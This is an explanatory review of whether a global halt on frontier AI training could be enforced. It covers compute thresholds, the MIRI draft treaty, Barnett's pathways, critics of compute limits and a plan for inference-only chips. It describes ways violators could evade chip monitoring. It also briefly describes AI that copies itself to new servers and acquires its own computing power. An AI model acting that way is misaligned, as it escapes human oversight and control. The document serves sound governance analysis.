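# Growing technical obstacles to halting AI development

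## What an enforceable halt would have to control

A halt to frontier AI development is a binding international ban on training AI models beyond a stated level. Frontier models are the most capable models of the day. Could governments enforce a halt, and for how much longer? A halt is enforceable if inspectors or intelligence agencies would probably notice violations large enough to matter while there was still time to act, and governments could then stop them. The window is the period in which a halt would be enforceable.

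AI developers have made the question of a halt less hypothetical. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that the industry should coordinate on the speed of progress. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models until it was confident of additional safeguards. Nobody outside a company enforces a pause like this, but a halt would need some way for rival states to check on each other.

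### How developers make and run a model

Nearly all proposals for a halt work by controlling hardware, because of how developers build AI models. A current model is a set of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. The largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. Developers start from random values, feed the model enormous quantities of text, compare its prediction of what comes next with what actually came next, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this many times in a long first stage called pre-training.

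In post-training, the developer keeps adjusting the weights with more targeted material, either examples of good answers (fine-tuning) or tasks on which the model earns a reward for success (reinforcement learning). Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, or post-train it further, without the developer's help.

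The unit of account is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip or a group of chips works. The total has grown enormously: Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, cite a 1.5-billion-fold rise over fourteen years for the top models. Analysts usually express computing capacity in H100-equivalents, after a widely used AI chip from Nvidia. An H100 working at about half its peak speed in low-precision arithmetic gets through roughly 10^15 operations a second, and from this anyone can work out how long a training run takes:

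time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 10^15 FLOP/s)

A run of 10^24 FLOP would take a single H100 about 32 years. Sixteen of them would need two years, and a thousand would need about twelve days. A run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy 100,000 H100s for nearly four months. (This assumes that big clusters waste no more time than small ones, which is generous.)

The chips also have to be close together. In a standard training run, each chip or small group of chips processes a different slice of the data and calculates changes to the weights. The chips must pool these changes before the next step can start, and the data they exchange is about as large as the model. Without very fast links, the chips would sit idle during this exchange, so developers wire thousands of them into a single cluster, usually on one site.

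Unlike training, inference doesn't require one large cluster. The weights stay fixed, so copies of the model can handle requests independently, and each copy needs only enough chips to hold the weights in memory. A company with millions of users may well run as many chips for inference as it used for training, but it can spread them across many sites. Methods for training one model across distant clusters would reduce this difference, so their progress matters a great deal for enforcement.

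*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) distinguishes three capacities that authorities may need: restricting training, restricting post-training and restricting inference. Which ones matter depends on when the halt begins. If nobody has yet trained a dangerous model, limits on training may be enough. Once someone has, governments would also have to monitor what people do with existing models, which is more intrusive.

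### The MIRI draft agreement

The most complete proposal for an enforceable halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its researchers expect that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text with commentary. The United States and China would lead the coalition, each with a veto, and the restrictions would last as long as necessary, potentially for decades.

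The core of the halt is a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to report the run in advance, give the coalition's staff supervised access to the code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. These runs could use only techniques on an approved list. Below 10^22 FLOP, developers could train freely. The coalition could also grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

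Existing models are harder to control. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of these have open weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. The treaty's drafters accept that governments cannot stop people from using them. They would instead cap further training of a model that predates the agreement at 10^23 FLOP, to prevent large modifications.

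These limits would be hard to enforce without knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each country would have to locate every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, register it and move it into a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A cluster of that size would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach the banned level of 10^24, so the owner of an undeclared one could exceed the first limit unnoticed but would struggle to reach the second.

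Owners could try to evade the rules by splitting a large cluster into sixteen-chip pieces. To prevent this, the definition of a cluster covers chips in the same place, chips in different machines joined by links faster than 25 gigabits a second, and chips networked to work on a task together. It also limits combined memory to 1,280 gigabytes. That is still enough memory to hold a trillion weights at one byte each, so the owner of a legal, unmonitored cluster could run a very large open-weight model. The regime allows this because it is aimed at the creation of new models.

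New chips are easier to track because very few firms can make them. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from fabrication through packaging and assembly to installation in a declared facility, and any plant where they could not track the chips would have to stop production. Countries outside the agreement would normally get neither chips nor the equipment to make them. The coalition's leaders could also cap yearly production.

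That last provision bears on the overhang objection, a common argument against any halt. If chips pile up and methods improve while large-scale training is paused, the first developer to resume could train at a scale nobody had tried before and make several steps of progress at once. Critics conclude that a halt might replace gradual progress, which people can watch and adapt to, with a sudden jump.

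Production caps limit the number of chips but don't remove those already made. Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning existing chips and the factories that make them, which might extend the breakout time (how long a violator would need to get from the permitted level to a dangerous one) to a decade or more. They decided against it to keep the benefits of existing AI, and are optimistic that strong verification and the will to enforce would compensate for the shorter breakout time.

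Inside the declared facilities, inspectors would check what the chips are doing by using cameras, measuring power and network traffic, and rerunning the workloads that operators declare. They could also rely on the fact that, with the methods of 2025, chips joined only by slow cables can run models but cannot usefully train one. If the checks did not satisfy the inspectors, the facility's operator would have to switch the chips off.

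Scher and colleagues thought this could work partly because, as of August 2025, existing models did not seem clearly capable enough that simply using them would bring superintelligence much closer. The regime depends heavily on that judgement, which is now more than a year old. They also warned that checking whether a chip is doing permitted inference would become harder, and perhaps impossible, as models improved.

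The drafters concede that the limit on research is the most controversial part. States would restrict work on much better or much cheaper training of general-purpose models, on training outside monitored facilities, and on faster AI chips. Without such limits, better algorithms would keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability (by a factor of three a year, on the estimate they use), and the clusters that inspectors must find would shrink, eventually to the size of consumer computers. Interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work provide much weaker evidence than a count of chips, but Scher and colleagues think they could give some assurance because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research.

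### Where to draw the line

All these limits use compute as a stand-in for danger. MIRI's companion post, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, explains why. Ideally the limits would apply to capabilities, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late. Anyone can estimate FLOP before training. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous capabilities miss risks that nobody has thought of.

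Nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous model would take, and the published proposals differ by a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four of them. Besides the two already described, it covers *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for two decades, and Anthony Aguirre's essay on preventing smarter-than-human general AI. The figures for Aguirre's proposal are in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*.

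| | Scher and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (an example) |
| Monitoring, licensing or registration of training from | 10^22 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | none given |
| Ban on post-training above | 10^23 FLOP | no number; a licence for changes that raise capability | none given | none given |
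| Ban on computing speed above | none given | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s, for inference | none given |
| Extra control of clusters from | 16 H100s (about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s) | 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s | none given |

10^17 FLOP/s is about a hundred H100s, and 10^20 is about a hundred thousand. The training figures are not quite comparable. Aguirre counts all the computation that fed into a model, including the training of any larger model that supplied its data, so distillation (training one model on the outputs of a more capable one) would not get a developer under his cap. Scher and colleagues apply their limit to each run, so they would have to rely on the approved list of techniques to catch distillation.

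MIRI's researchers deliberately set their proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP below the frontier. Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two strong open-weight models of 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and a run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. The researchers wanted a margin because they assumed that one or two years would pass before any agreement took effect, during which better methods would make a run of 10^24 FLOP more productive. They still call the number a gamble. As a reader pointed out under the post, the limit is also far stricter than existing law. The European Union's AI Act applies its "systemic risk" label at 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model at 10^26, but neither law bans anything at those levels.

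A low limit on training compute would be safer but harder to enforce, because smaller runs are less visible. Building a cluster of 100,000 chips is conspicuous. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* reports that customers can often rent hundreds or low thousands of chips from cloud providers for weeks to months, which is enough for a run on the order of 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's researchers acknowledge the trade-off and say they mostly chose not to weigh it. They also grant that clusters of 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably. One reader thought it possible that 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on one H100, would suffice for superintelligence, and argued for planning around never having to enforce a limit that low.

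The limits would also have to change over time. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the coalition's technical body could change them immediately in an emergency, but after thirty days the change would need the leading states' approval. Aguirre's proposed international agency could lower its cap to compensate for better algorithms, and Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest an expert panel to track how little compute a model needs to match earlier results. Each reduction would extend the ban to smaller clusters, which somebody would have to find.

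### The three enforcement tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break the agreement must be under control. They derive three tasks from it.

- Preventing escape from the control regime means making sure that nobody misuses monitored chips. It succeeds if no monitored facility breaks the rules.
- Preventing uncontrolled acquisition means following new chips from the factory. It succeeds if all those that could contribute to a violation end up in monitored facilities.
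- Detecting hidden capacity means finding chips that already exist and that their owners have not declared. It succeeds if no unknown facility is large enough for a violation.

If governments track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement starts, because the hidden stock can no longer grow. They need that search even if new production will soon far exceed the old stock. As Scher and colleagues argue, the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total.

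Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls, since a small facility looks much like any other building. As a crude fallback, a government can always cut the power to known chips. Their analysis covers specialised AI chips but not consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors, so it would no longer suffice if those could ever be used for a dangerous run. It also doesn't cover what happens after detection, when a government still has to stop the run before it is complete.

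## The case that a halt is becoming unenforceable, or already is

Koopmanschap and Barten's three tasks begin when a control regime comes into force, but governments could lose the means of building one before then. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists the ways this could happen, taking the MIRI draft treaty as the regime that governments might one day want. Barnett defines the option of a halt as surviving as long as major governments could still impose sufficient restrictions if they came to find the risks unacceptable. He thinks they still have a chance to keep that option if they act soon. His institute, MIRI, goes further in the *Summary* (2026) of its governance research, where it favours building an "off switch" for AI development and then probably using it.

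Other writers, most of whom are writing about existing regulation rather than a halt, think compute limits are already a poor tool. They agree with Barnett about most of the trends but recommend nearly the opposite.

### Barnett's pathways

Barnett describes fifteen pathways in four groups. The hardware group covers chips that governments cannot find, chip factories they cannot watch, and monitoring that someone evades. Smugglers could move chips secretly, a state that expects a ban might stockpile them beforehand, and states may hold many in military data centres that they don't want rivals to enter. Monitoring can also fail without anyone cheating. A state that suspects its rival of evading the monitoring may demand to see every workload in full or, as a last resort, insist that the rival disconnect its chips in front of the suspicious state's inspectors. Disconnecting the chips would also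 end ordinary use of AI, which makes a halt much more expensive.

Compute limits also stop working if a developer can train a dangerous model below the limit, or on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Better algorithms make both easier, and distributed training lets a developer split a large run across small, legal clusters. As the limits become less effective, the remedies become more intrusive. Governments might lower the size above which clusters must be monitored, and ask internet providers or intelligence agencies to look for signs of distributed training.

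The dangerous-model group covers training such a model, releasing it, and releasing AI that can run without human help. For an AI that copies itself to new servers and finds its own computing power, he cites a RAND report on countermeasures as extreme as high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and a global internet shutdown, though even these might not work.

The political pathways are mostly separate from the technical question, but a country that bars inspectors from its military sites undermines the count of chips everywhere else. Barnett sees some precedent for such inspections in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

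He also marks which pathways could directly cause others, which ones would make others worse, and how hard each would be to reverse. Put into words, his grid looks like this ("dangerous model" is short for a catastrophically dangerous one):

| Pathway | Reversing it | May directly cause | Makes worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing chips untracked | difficult | training of a dangerous model | distributed training, algorithmic progress, failed research limits, refused inspections, weak deterrence |
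| New chips untracked | difficult | training of a dangerous model | the same five |
| Chip monitoring subverted | reversible | training of a dangerous model, refused inspections | distributed training |
| Distributed training | difficult | training of a dangerous model | algorithmic progress, release of a dangerous model, refused inspections |
| Algorithmic progress | almost impossible | training of a dangerous model | distributed training |
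| New paradigms, inference scaling | almost impossible | training of a dangerous model | refused inspections |
| Research limits fail | difficult | distributed training, algorithmic progress, new paradigms | none |
| Training of a dangerous model | almost impossible | its release, release of autonomous AI | failed research limits |
| Release of a dangerous model | almost impossible | none | failed research limits |
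| Release of autonomous AI | almost impossible | none | none |
| Dependence on AI, public support for it | difficult | none | training and release of a dangerous model, company influence |
| Influence of AI companies | reversible | none | dependence and public support, refused inspections |
| States refuse inspections | reversible | failed research limits, training of a dangerous model | all three hardware failures |
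| Weak deterrence | reversible | failed research limits | refused inspections |
| Geopolitical change | difficult | training of a dangerous model | untracked chips (existing and new), refused inspections, weak deterrence |

Eight of the other fourteen pathways lead directly to the training of a dangerous model, more than lead directly to anything else. Some of the pathways also form a loop. A model able to do AI research would weaken any ban on research, because such a ban relies on keeping track of human researchers. If the ban failed, algorithms and distributed training could improve, making the next dangerous model easier to train.

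Barnett counts refused inspections as reversible, presumably because a later government can let the inspectors in. That mild grade can mislead, because by then the refusal may have allowed someone to build a model that nobody can withdraw.

The grades are his own judgement, and his text doesn't always match them. He rates the loss of existing chips as difficult to reverse, yet he writes that widespread proliferation "might be effectively irreversible". The grades also don't measure how much harm an irreversible change does. Algorithmic progress is about as permanent as anything on the list, because nobody can make researchers forget a published method, but governments could still compensate for some of it by lowering the limit.

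### Once a dangerous model exists

Barnett uses "catastrophically dangerous" to cover models that could directly cause catastrophic harm, models that could substantially help someone develop such models, and any model that someone could modify to do either.

Barnett argues that a company that agreed to delete such a model could not prove to another country that it had done so, and calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. The weights are a file, and those of the top open-weight models come to about a terabyte, roughly what a laptop's drive holds. Ordinary training already creates many copies, because developers load the weights onto many chips and save intermediate versions along the way. Tamper-proof logs would not be enough to prove deletion, because someone could still extract the weights from secure hardware through a side channel, which means inferring the data on a chip from physical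 traces such as its power use. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider.

Nuclear inspectors can detect diverted plutonium by checking for missing material. Copying an AI model's files leaves the originals unchanged, so a similar check would not reveal the copy.

If other countries cannot confirm that a model is gone, they have to control its use, which is much harder than controlling its training. Developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but a one-terabyte model would fit on one of the sixteen-chip clusters that the MIRI draft exempts from declaration. To contain it, inspectors would have to find clusters that small or smaller, then check that nobody was using the chips for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons or doing AI research, or that the chips ran only approved models.

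Barnett concludes that never training such a model would be far less costly. On this argument, the chance to enforce a halt disappears, or at least shrinks sharply, once the first such training run succeeds, even if the developer keeps the weights secret. He warns that, without a reporting requirement, a company could train and release the model before any official knew it existed.

The claim about deletion looks solid, but whether it means the window has closed depends on the danger, because weights can't be used without chips. Sixteen hidden chips might run only a few copies of a model that automates AI research, which may not achieve much. Barnett similarly allows that if dangerous results took a lot of inference, they might be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already watch. But if the danger is a model that can guide someone through making a pathogen, one copy might be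 enough, and small clusters would matter a great deal.

His plan lets people go on using today's models because, he writes, they are not catastrophically dangerous. People who think a halt is already impossible dispute this. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a Washington Free Beacon opinion article, points out that Chinese hackers have used an open-weight model to break into Taiwanese government websites, and concludes that it is too late to keep developers from building such weapons. The example supports the claim, which Barnett also makes, that nobody can take back a released capability, but it is weaker evidence about capabilities that no model has yet.

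The article's other evidence is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when the treaty was ratified, and four more countries have acquired them since. That is arguably a decent result over more than half a century for a treaty meant to slow the spread of a technology. A halt would have less room for failure, since in MIRI's view a single developer of superintelligence could cause a catastrophe.

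### Acting without a warning

Barnett thinks governments will get no signal that a halt is about to become unenforceable. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict before training what a model will be able to do, or how to measure whether a model could by itself set off the development of a dangerous one. Benchmarks often miss the capabilities that matter, and nobody can translate a score into a level of risk with any confidence. Governments may learn only afterwards that it is too late to enforce a halt, so he advises them to act early instead of waiting for clearer signals.

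Not knowing when a halt becomes unenforceable is not enough to justify early measures. That point might be decades away or already past, and in either case the measures would achieve little. They make sense only if they would keep a halt possible and their burden is small compared with what governments stand to lose.

Barnett's measures would be much less burdensome than a halt. Governments would locate stocks of chips and require always-on location tracking in new ones. They would restrict direct chip sales to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large data centres instead. They would keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspection, fund research on chip monitoring, and require developers to report capabilities, incidents and hardware. The United States and China would begin to exchange information. Some of these measures would inconvenience people with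 no interest in frontier AI, such as university researchers who want their own machines. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists more serious harms that badly handled restraint could cause, including concentrated power, a political backlash and ground lost to authoritarian governments. Its author still wants governments to be able to restrain AI development.

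It is less clear that these measures would keep the option open. The pathways that Barnett grades as almost impossible to reverse are algorithmic progress, new paradigms and the three that involve dangerous models, but his recommendations deal mostly with chips and diplomacy. Reporting duties might reveal that a company was about to train a dangerous model, but none of the measures would stop the company or slow research. Even if a government adopted them all, the compute needed for a dangerous training run could fall until the run fitted on clusters that the government's trackers could not find. Anyone who accepts his whole argument has reason to restrict research and training now, which is closer to his institute's position than to the paper's advice.

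A better reason to start early is that the tools take years to build. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty hardware mechanisms for monitoring chips, verifying what they do and enforcing limits. Those a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant meters inside the chips, were the least mature. They would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, by an earlier estimate that Ansari adopts, and another 4 years to spread widely enough, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Ansari thinks chip manufacturing may stay concentrated enough for such controls for only about that long. A government that waited for an unmistakable warning would probably not have these meters when it needed them, though it could still use cruder methods, such as inspectors, cameras and cutting the power.

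*Radical Optionality* applies the same reasoning to institutions. Governments that regulate too early may lock in badly designed rules, but building the capacity to govern AI takes so long that they may run out of time if they wait for certainty.

### The case against compute limits

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, criticised the thresholds that American and European authorities had recently adopted. Neither had explained why it chose its figure (10^26 FLOP in the US and 10^25 in the EU), and no model in use at the time exceeded the American one.

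Hooker's main objection to compute thresholds is that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion weights, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM with only 4.5% as many weights. Hooker found a growing number of large models that scored below the best small one on a public leaderboard of open models. She attributes much of the improvement to cleaner data and better optimisation, including further training on examples of instructions. She also argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can tell whether a threshold is in the right place. The rules also don't specify which operations count, so developers have room to manipulate the figure.

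Some of her evidence is about the number of weights, not training compute. A small model can be trained on far more text than a large one, which makes up much of the difference in compute. But defenders of compute governance concede the broader point. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which argues for governing AI through chips, predicts that progress in hardware and software will weaken many of the mechanisms it proposes, and that people will increasingly reach risky capabilities with "ungovernable" compute.

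Hooker's alternatives would do little for a halt. She suggests a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, and an index that combines several measures of risk. These would help a regulator examine each year's riskiest models. But if the frontier kept rising, the threshold would rise too, and a halt needs a limit that stays fixed or falls.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, replied that Hooker had paid too little attention to what thresholds are for. Like MIRI's researchers, they value compute because the figure is available before training. A regulator can also check it with the company that supplied the computing power, and a developer who reduces compute to escape a rule will usually end up with a weaker model. Because compute is only a crude guide to danger, Heim and Koessler want regulators to use thresholds as an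 initial filter to identify models for closer examination. The results would help decide what the developer must do. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that requiring developers to register models above a threshold has little downside, and that thresholds may be the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate AI systems competently.

This argument justifies registration but is a poor defence of a ban. Heim and Koessler hold that compute alone should generally not determine which safeguards a developer needs, although they accept precautionary measures that regulators can later lift. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) goes further and rejects using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, which is how a halt would use it. A regulator who misses a dangerous small model can change the filter the next year, but if Barnett is right about deletion, a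 halt that misses one may have failed permanently.

Part of the defence is also out of date. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and 14% in the largest typical case they knew of. Companies have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* reports that compute for this training had grown about tenfold every three to five months, against four- to fivefold a year for pre-training, and could soon make up most of the total. Caputo's essay *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that governments were writing rules on the assumption that larger pre-training runs were the path to stronger AI just as companies were turning to other methods. The shift is a serious problem for a law that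 counts only pre-training, but a smaller one for the MIRI draft, which also caps the post-training of existing models.

Two newsletter articles disagree about whether compute thresholds are useful. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out that compute costs money, so developers will try to use less of it even without a legal reason to. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies, in effect, that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear there first. Both could be right, because the first company to reach a new capability tends to use a lot of compute and others then match it with less. In that case, a compute limit would be fairly good at preventing new capabilities but bad at containing existing ones. Preventing new ones is most of what a halt has to do, though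 a long halt would give developers time to find ways to reach the next capability under the limit.

### Agreement on the facts, disagreement on policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the objection to every policy that tries to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls such non-proliferation policies infeasible to enforce. Many organisations share their complete code, data and training methods. Training a leading model is expensive, but a country can easily afford it, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost for everyone else. As training gets cheaper, monitoring data centres becomes impractical, and governments would need "increasingly draconian measures" to keep the restrictions effective.

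In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they compare AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear non-proliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no comparable physical bottleneck for AI, and expect adversaries to match the most advanced models within months. If controls can delay adversaries by only a few months, they argue, governments should use the time to strengthen their defences. They also warn that one breakthrough in cheap training could defeat a regime that relies on a single chokepoint.

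Barnett also expects better algorithms to push controls down to smaller clusters, and he expects the controls to become more intrusive, but he concludes that governments should prepare to restrain AI while they still can. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. This means paying people to find software flaws, helping hospitals and power grids defend themselves, and screening orders for synthetic DNA, all of which help no matter who has the AI.

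The policies differ because the two sides fear different things. Narayanan and Kapoor worry mainly about people who use AI to do harm, and they regard catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers never intended, as by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. Barnett's concerns include human extinction, and resilience can't help if nobody survives to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this, writing that if future AI were a superintelligence, non-proliferation would be appealing and "possibly even a necessary" intervention. They also admit that open model releases, which they favour for resilience, might make a superintelligence harder to control. So they advise governments to pursue such measures cautiously and be ready to change course. This only works if governments can still change course, and Barnett argues that they may not be able to once model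 weights are released.

Their evidence about followers also has limits. Followers trail by a few months while the frontier keeps moving and they can learn from the leaders. That gap indicates how soon they would match today's best models if a halt began tomorrow. To go beyond those models, they would have to make their own advances using whatever compute they could hide.

The two sides could cooperate on some measures, since both want developers to report incidents and whistleblowers to be protected. They would clash over who gets to own AI chips, because Barnett wants small buyers to have fewer of them, while Narayanan and Kapoor want AI to be widely available for defence. They also disagree about whether AI has an equivalent of enriched uranium. Barnett thinks it has something close. A small number of plants make virtually all high-end AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers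 for memory and equipment.

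## The case that a halt stays enforceable through control of chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a plan for a "hardwired pause" that exploits this bottleneck. For about ten years, governments would stop the production of chips that can train AI models but let factories make chips that can only run existing models. Two of the co-authors, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan in an interview with the science magazine Nautilus. They and the economist Barry Eichengreen also wrote an opinion article, *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint carried in English. They write that a global pause on frontier training is feasible and could last a decade or more.

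### How the hardwired pause would work

The plan's first step is for chip makers to switch from making the general-purpose AI chips that fill large data centres to making inference-only chips, which can run a finished model but are of no practical use for training a new one. Holliday says designers could also make these chips run only models that had passed safety standards. Governments could enforce the switch because chip factories depend on a few suppliers, including the only company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

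Existing chips are harder to deal with. Data centres would go on using them while production of the new chips ramped up. Governments would have to find and register the vast majority of the old chips, check that nobody was training on them, and retire them as replacements arrived. Fithian expects most to be easy to find, because a business that buys $10 million of computers tells the tax authorities in order to claim the deduction. Tax filings are a good reason to expect a nearly complete list of commercial chips in the United States, but they don't help much with military data centres, or with a state that set out to hide some of its stock.

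*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests a cruder rule as a stopgap. American companies would have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers until regulators had something better. A regulator could adopt this rule without new hardware, but someone would still have to check that companies were using their chips as they claimed.

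The plan departs most from the MIRI draft in retiring old chips. Scher and colleagues decided against destroying chips because they wanted to keep the benefits of existing AI. Eichengreen and colleagues think the old chips can be retired without losing those benefits, since the replacements would do the same inference. If that worked, much less hardware would be available if a race resumed, which would address a large part of the overhang objection. Retiring the chips would also be expensive, because companies have made enormous commitments to general-purpose chips and the owners would have to write off many of them early.

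Eichengreen and colleagues suggest allowing some training in "scientific preserves" under international control, where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared, transparent work. These preserves would need close supervision because they would be the only places where a large training cluster could legally exist.

Fithian thinks a violation would have to be large to matter, which favours inspectors. He estimates that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, that comes to at least 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the level at which the MIRI draft would ban training. Eichengreen and colleagues argue that going well beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that the violator would have to convince the world throughout that the chips were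 doing something else, such as profitable inference.

The MIRI draft is meant to stop training runs that cost about a million dollars, while the hardwired pause is meant to stop anyone from advancing the frontier. Eichengreen and colleagues concede that a small model trained on a single computer may be undetectable. If a run of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP were enough to produce a dangerous model, their favourable numbers would no longer apply.

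Fithian also points out that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone. That makes it difficult for China to develop frontier AI in secret. It also means that most of the chips to monitor are American, so the United States would have to let Chinese inspectors see far more than American inspectors would see in China.

### Where the ten years come from

Eichengreen and colleagues make the length of the pause depend on how fast training becomes more efficient. Suppose that ten years into the pause, a violator wanted to repeat the Astra run in the same four to six months. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, the estimate behind the MIRI draft, two chips would be enough. The violator would need about 100 chips if the compute needed halved each year, and about 1,700 if it fell by only a third each year.

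Repeating Astra's training run might not matter, because people would still be using Astra itself. But if better training methods keep cutting the compute needed by a factor of three a year, even a run with a hundred times Astra's compute would fit on about 170 chips after ten years. The ten-year figure therefore makes sense only if progress in training methods slows a lot during the pause. That is somewhat plausible, because researchers test new methods on large numbers of chips, and a pause would take many of those away. The MIRI draft goes further and restricts the research itself. Eichengreen and colleagues rely on hardware controls in their article and acknowledge that cheating could become easier to hide as algorithms improve.

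They also assume that the United States and China both want a pause, provided each can be confident that the other is pausing. Neither government has to like or trust the other. Fithian thinks that if one of them refused, other countries could slow its AI development a lot by withholding equipment, but that imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing on one.

Neither government currently wants this, and neither do some people who call for slower progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei's statement of November 2026 that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons in that passage (authoritarian states must not get there first, AI has great benefits, and safe AI is possible) are mostly about whether a pause is desirable. Lifland wants the United States to pause as soon as possible,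 partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, or thirteen to fourteen months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. On those numbers, the United States might be able to halt alone for about a year before Chinese models caught up. That might be long enough to negotiate, but it is far less than ten years.

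Eichengreen and colleagues use game theory to argue that governments would keep to a deal in the years after it was made. Governments would face the same choice repeatedly, so one that cheated would gain once and then lose the benefits of cooperation. If monitoring made discovery likely, cheating would leave a government worse off. The argument requires patient governments, a caveat Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge. It also requires a later round in which the others can punish the cheat. A government that expected superintelligence to give it a permanent advantage would have little reason to fear retaliation, so inspectors would have to catch its training run while it was still under way.

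### What an inference-only chip is

A general-purpose AI chip treats a model's weights as data. It fetches them from memory, combines them with the user's input, and can just as easily overwrite them with new values, as happens in training. This flexibility uses a lot of energy. AI Central's *Hardwired* reports that modern AI chips use roughly 90% of their energy to move data.

Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, removes most of that traffic by building the weights into the chip. Its first product, the HC1, contains Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. The factory etches the weights into the circuitry, where a single transistor can both store a value and do the multiplication that uses it. A small amount of ordinary memory holds the current conversation. Nothing on the chip can rewrite the etched weights, so the owner cannot load another model.

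Taalas claims about 17,000 tokens (word fragments) per second for each user, 74 times the speed of Nvidia's H200, on a card that draws about 200 watts. It puts the cost at 0.75 cents per million tokens, against roughly two cents on Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips. No independent tests of these figures had appeared when AI Central described the chip. To update the model, the company changes two of the chip's roughly 100 metal layers. It says it can ship new cards about two months after receiving the weights.

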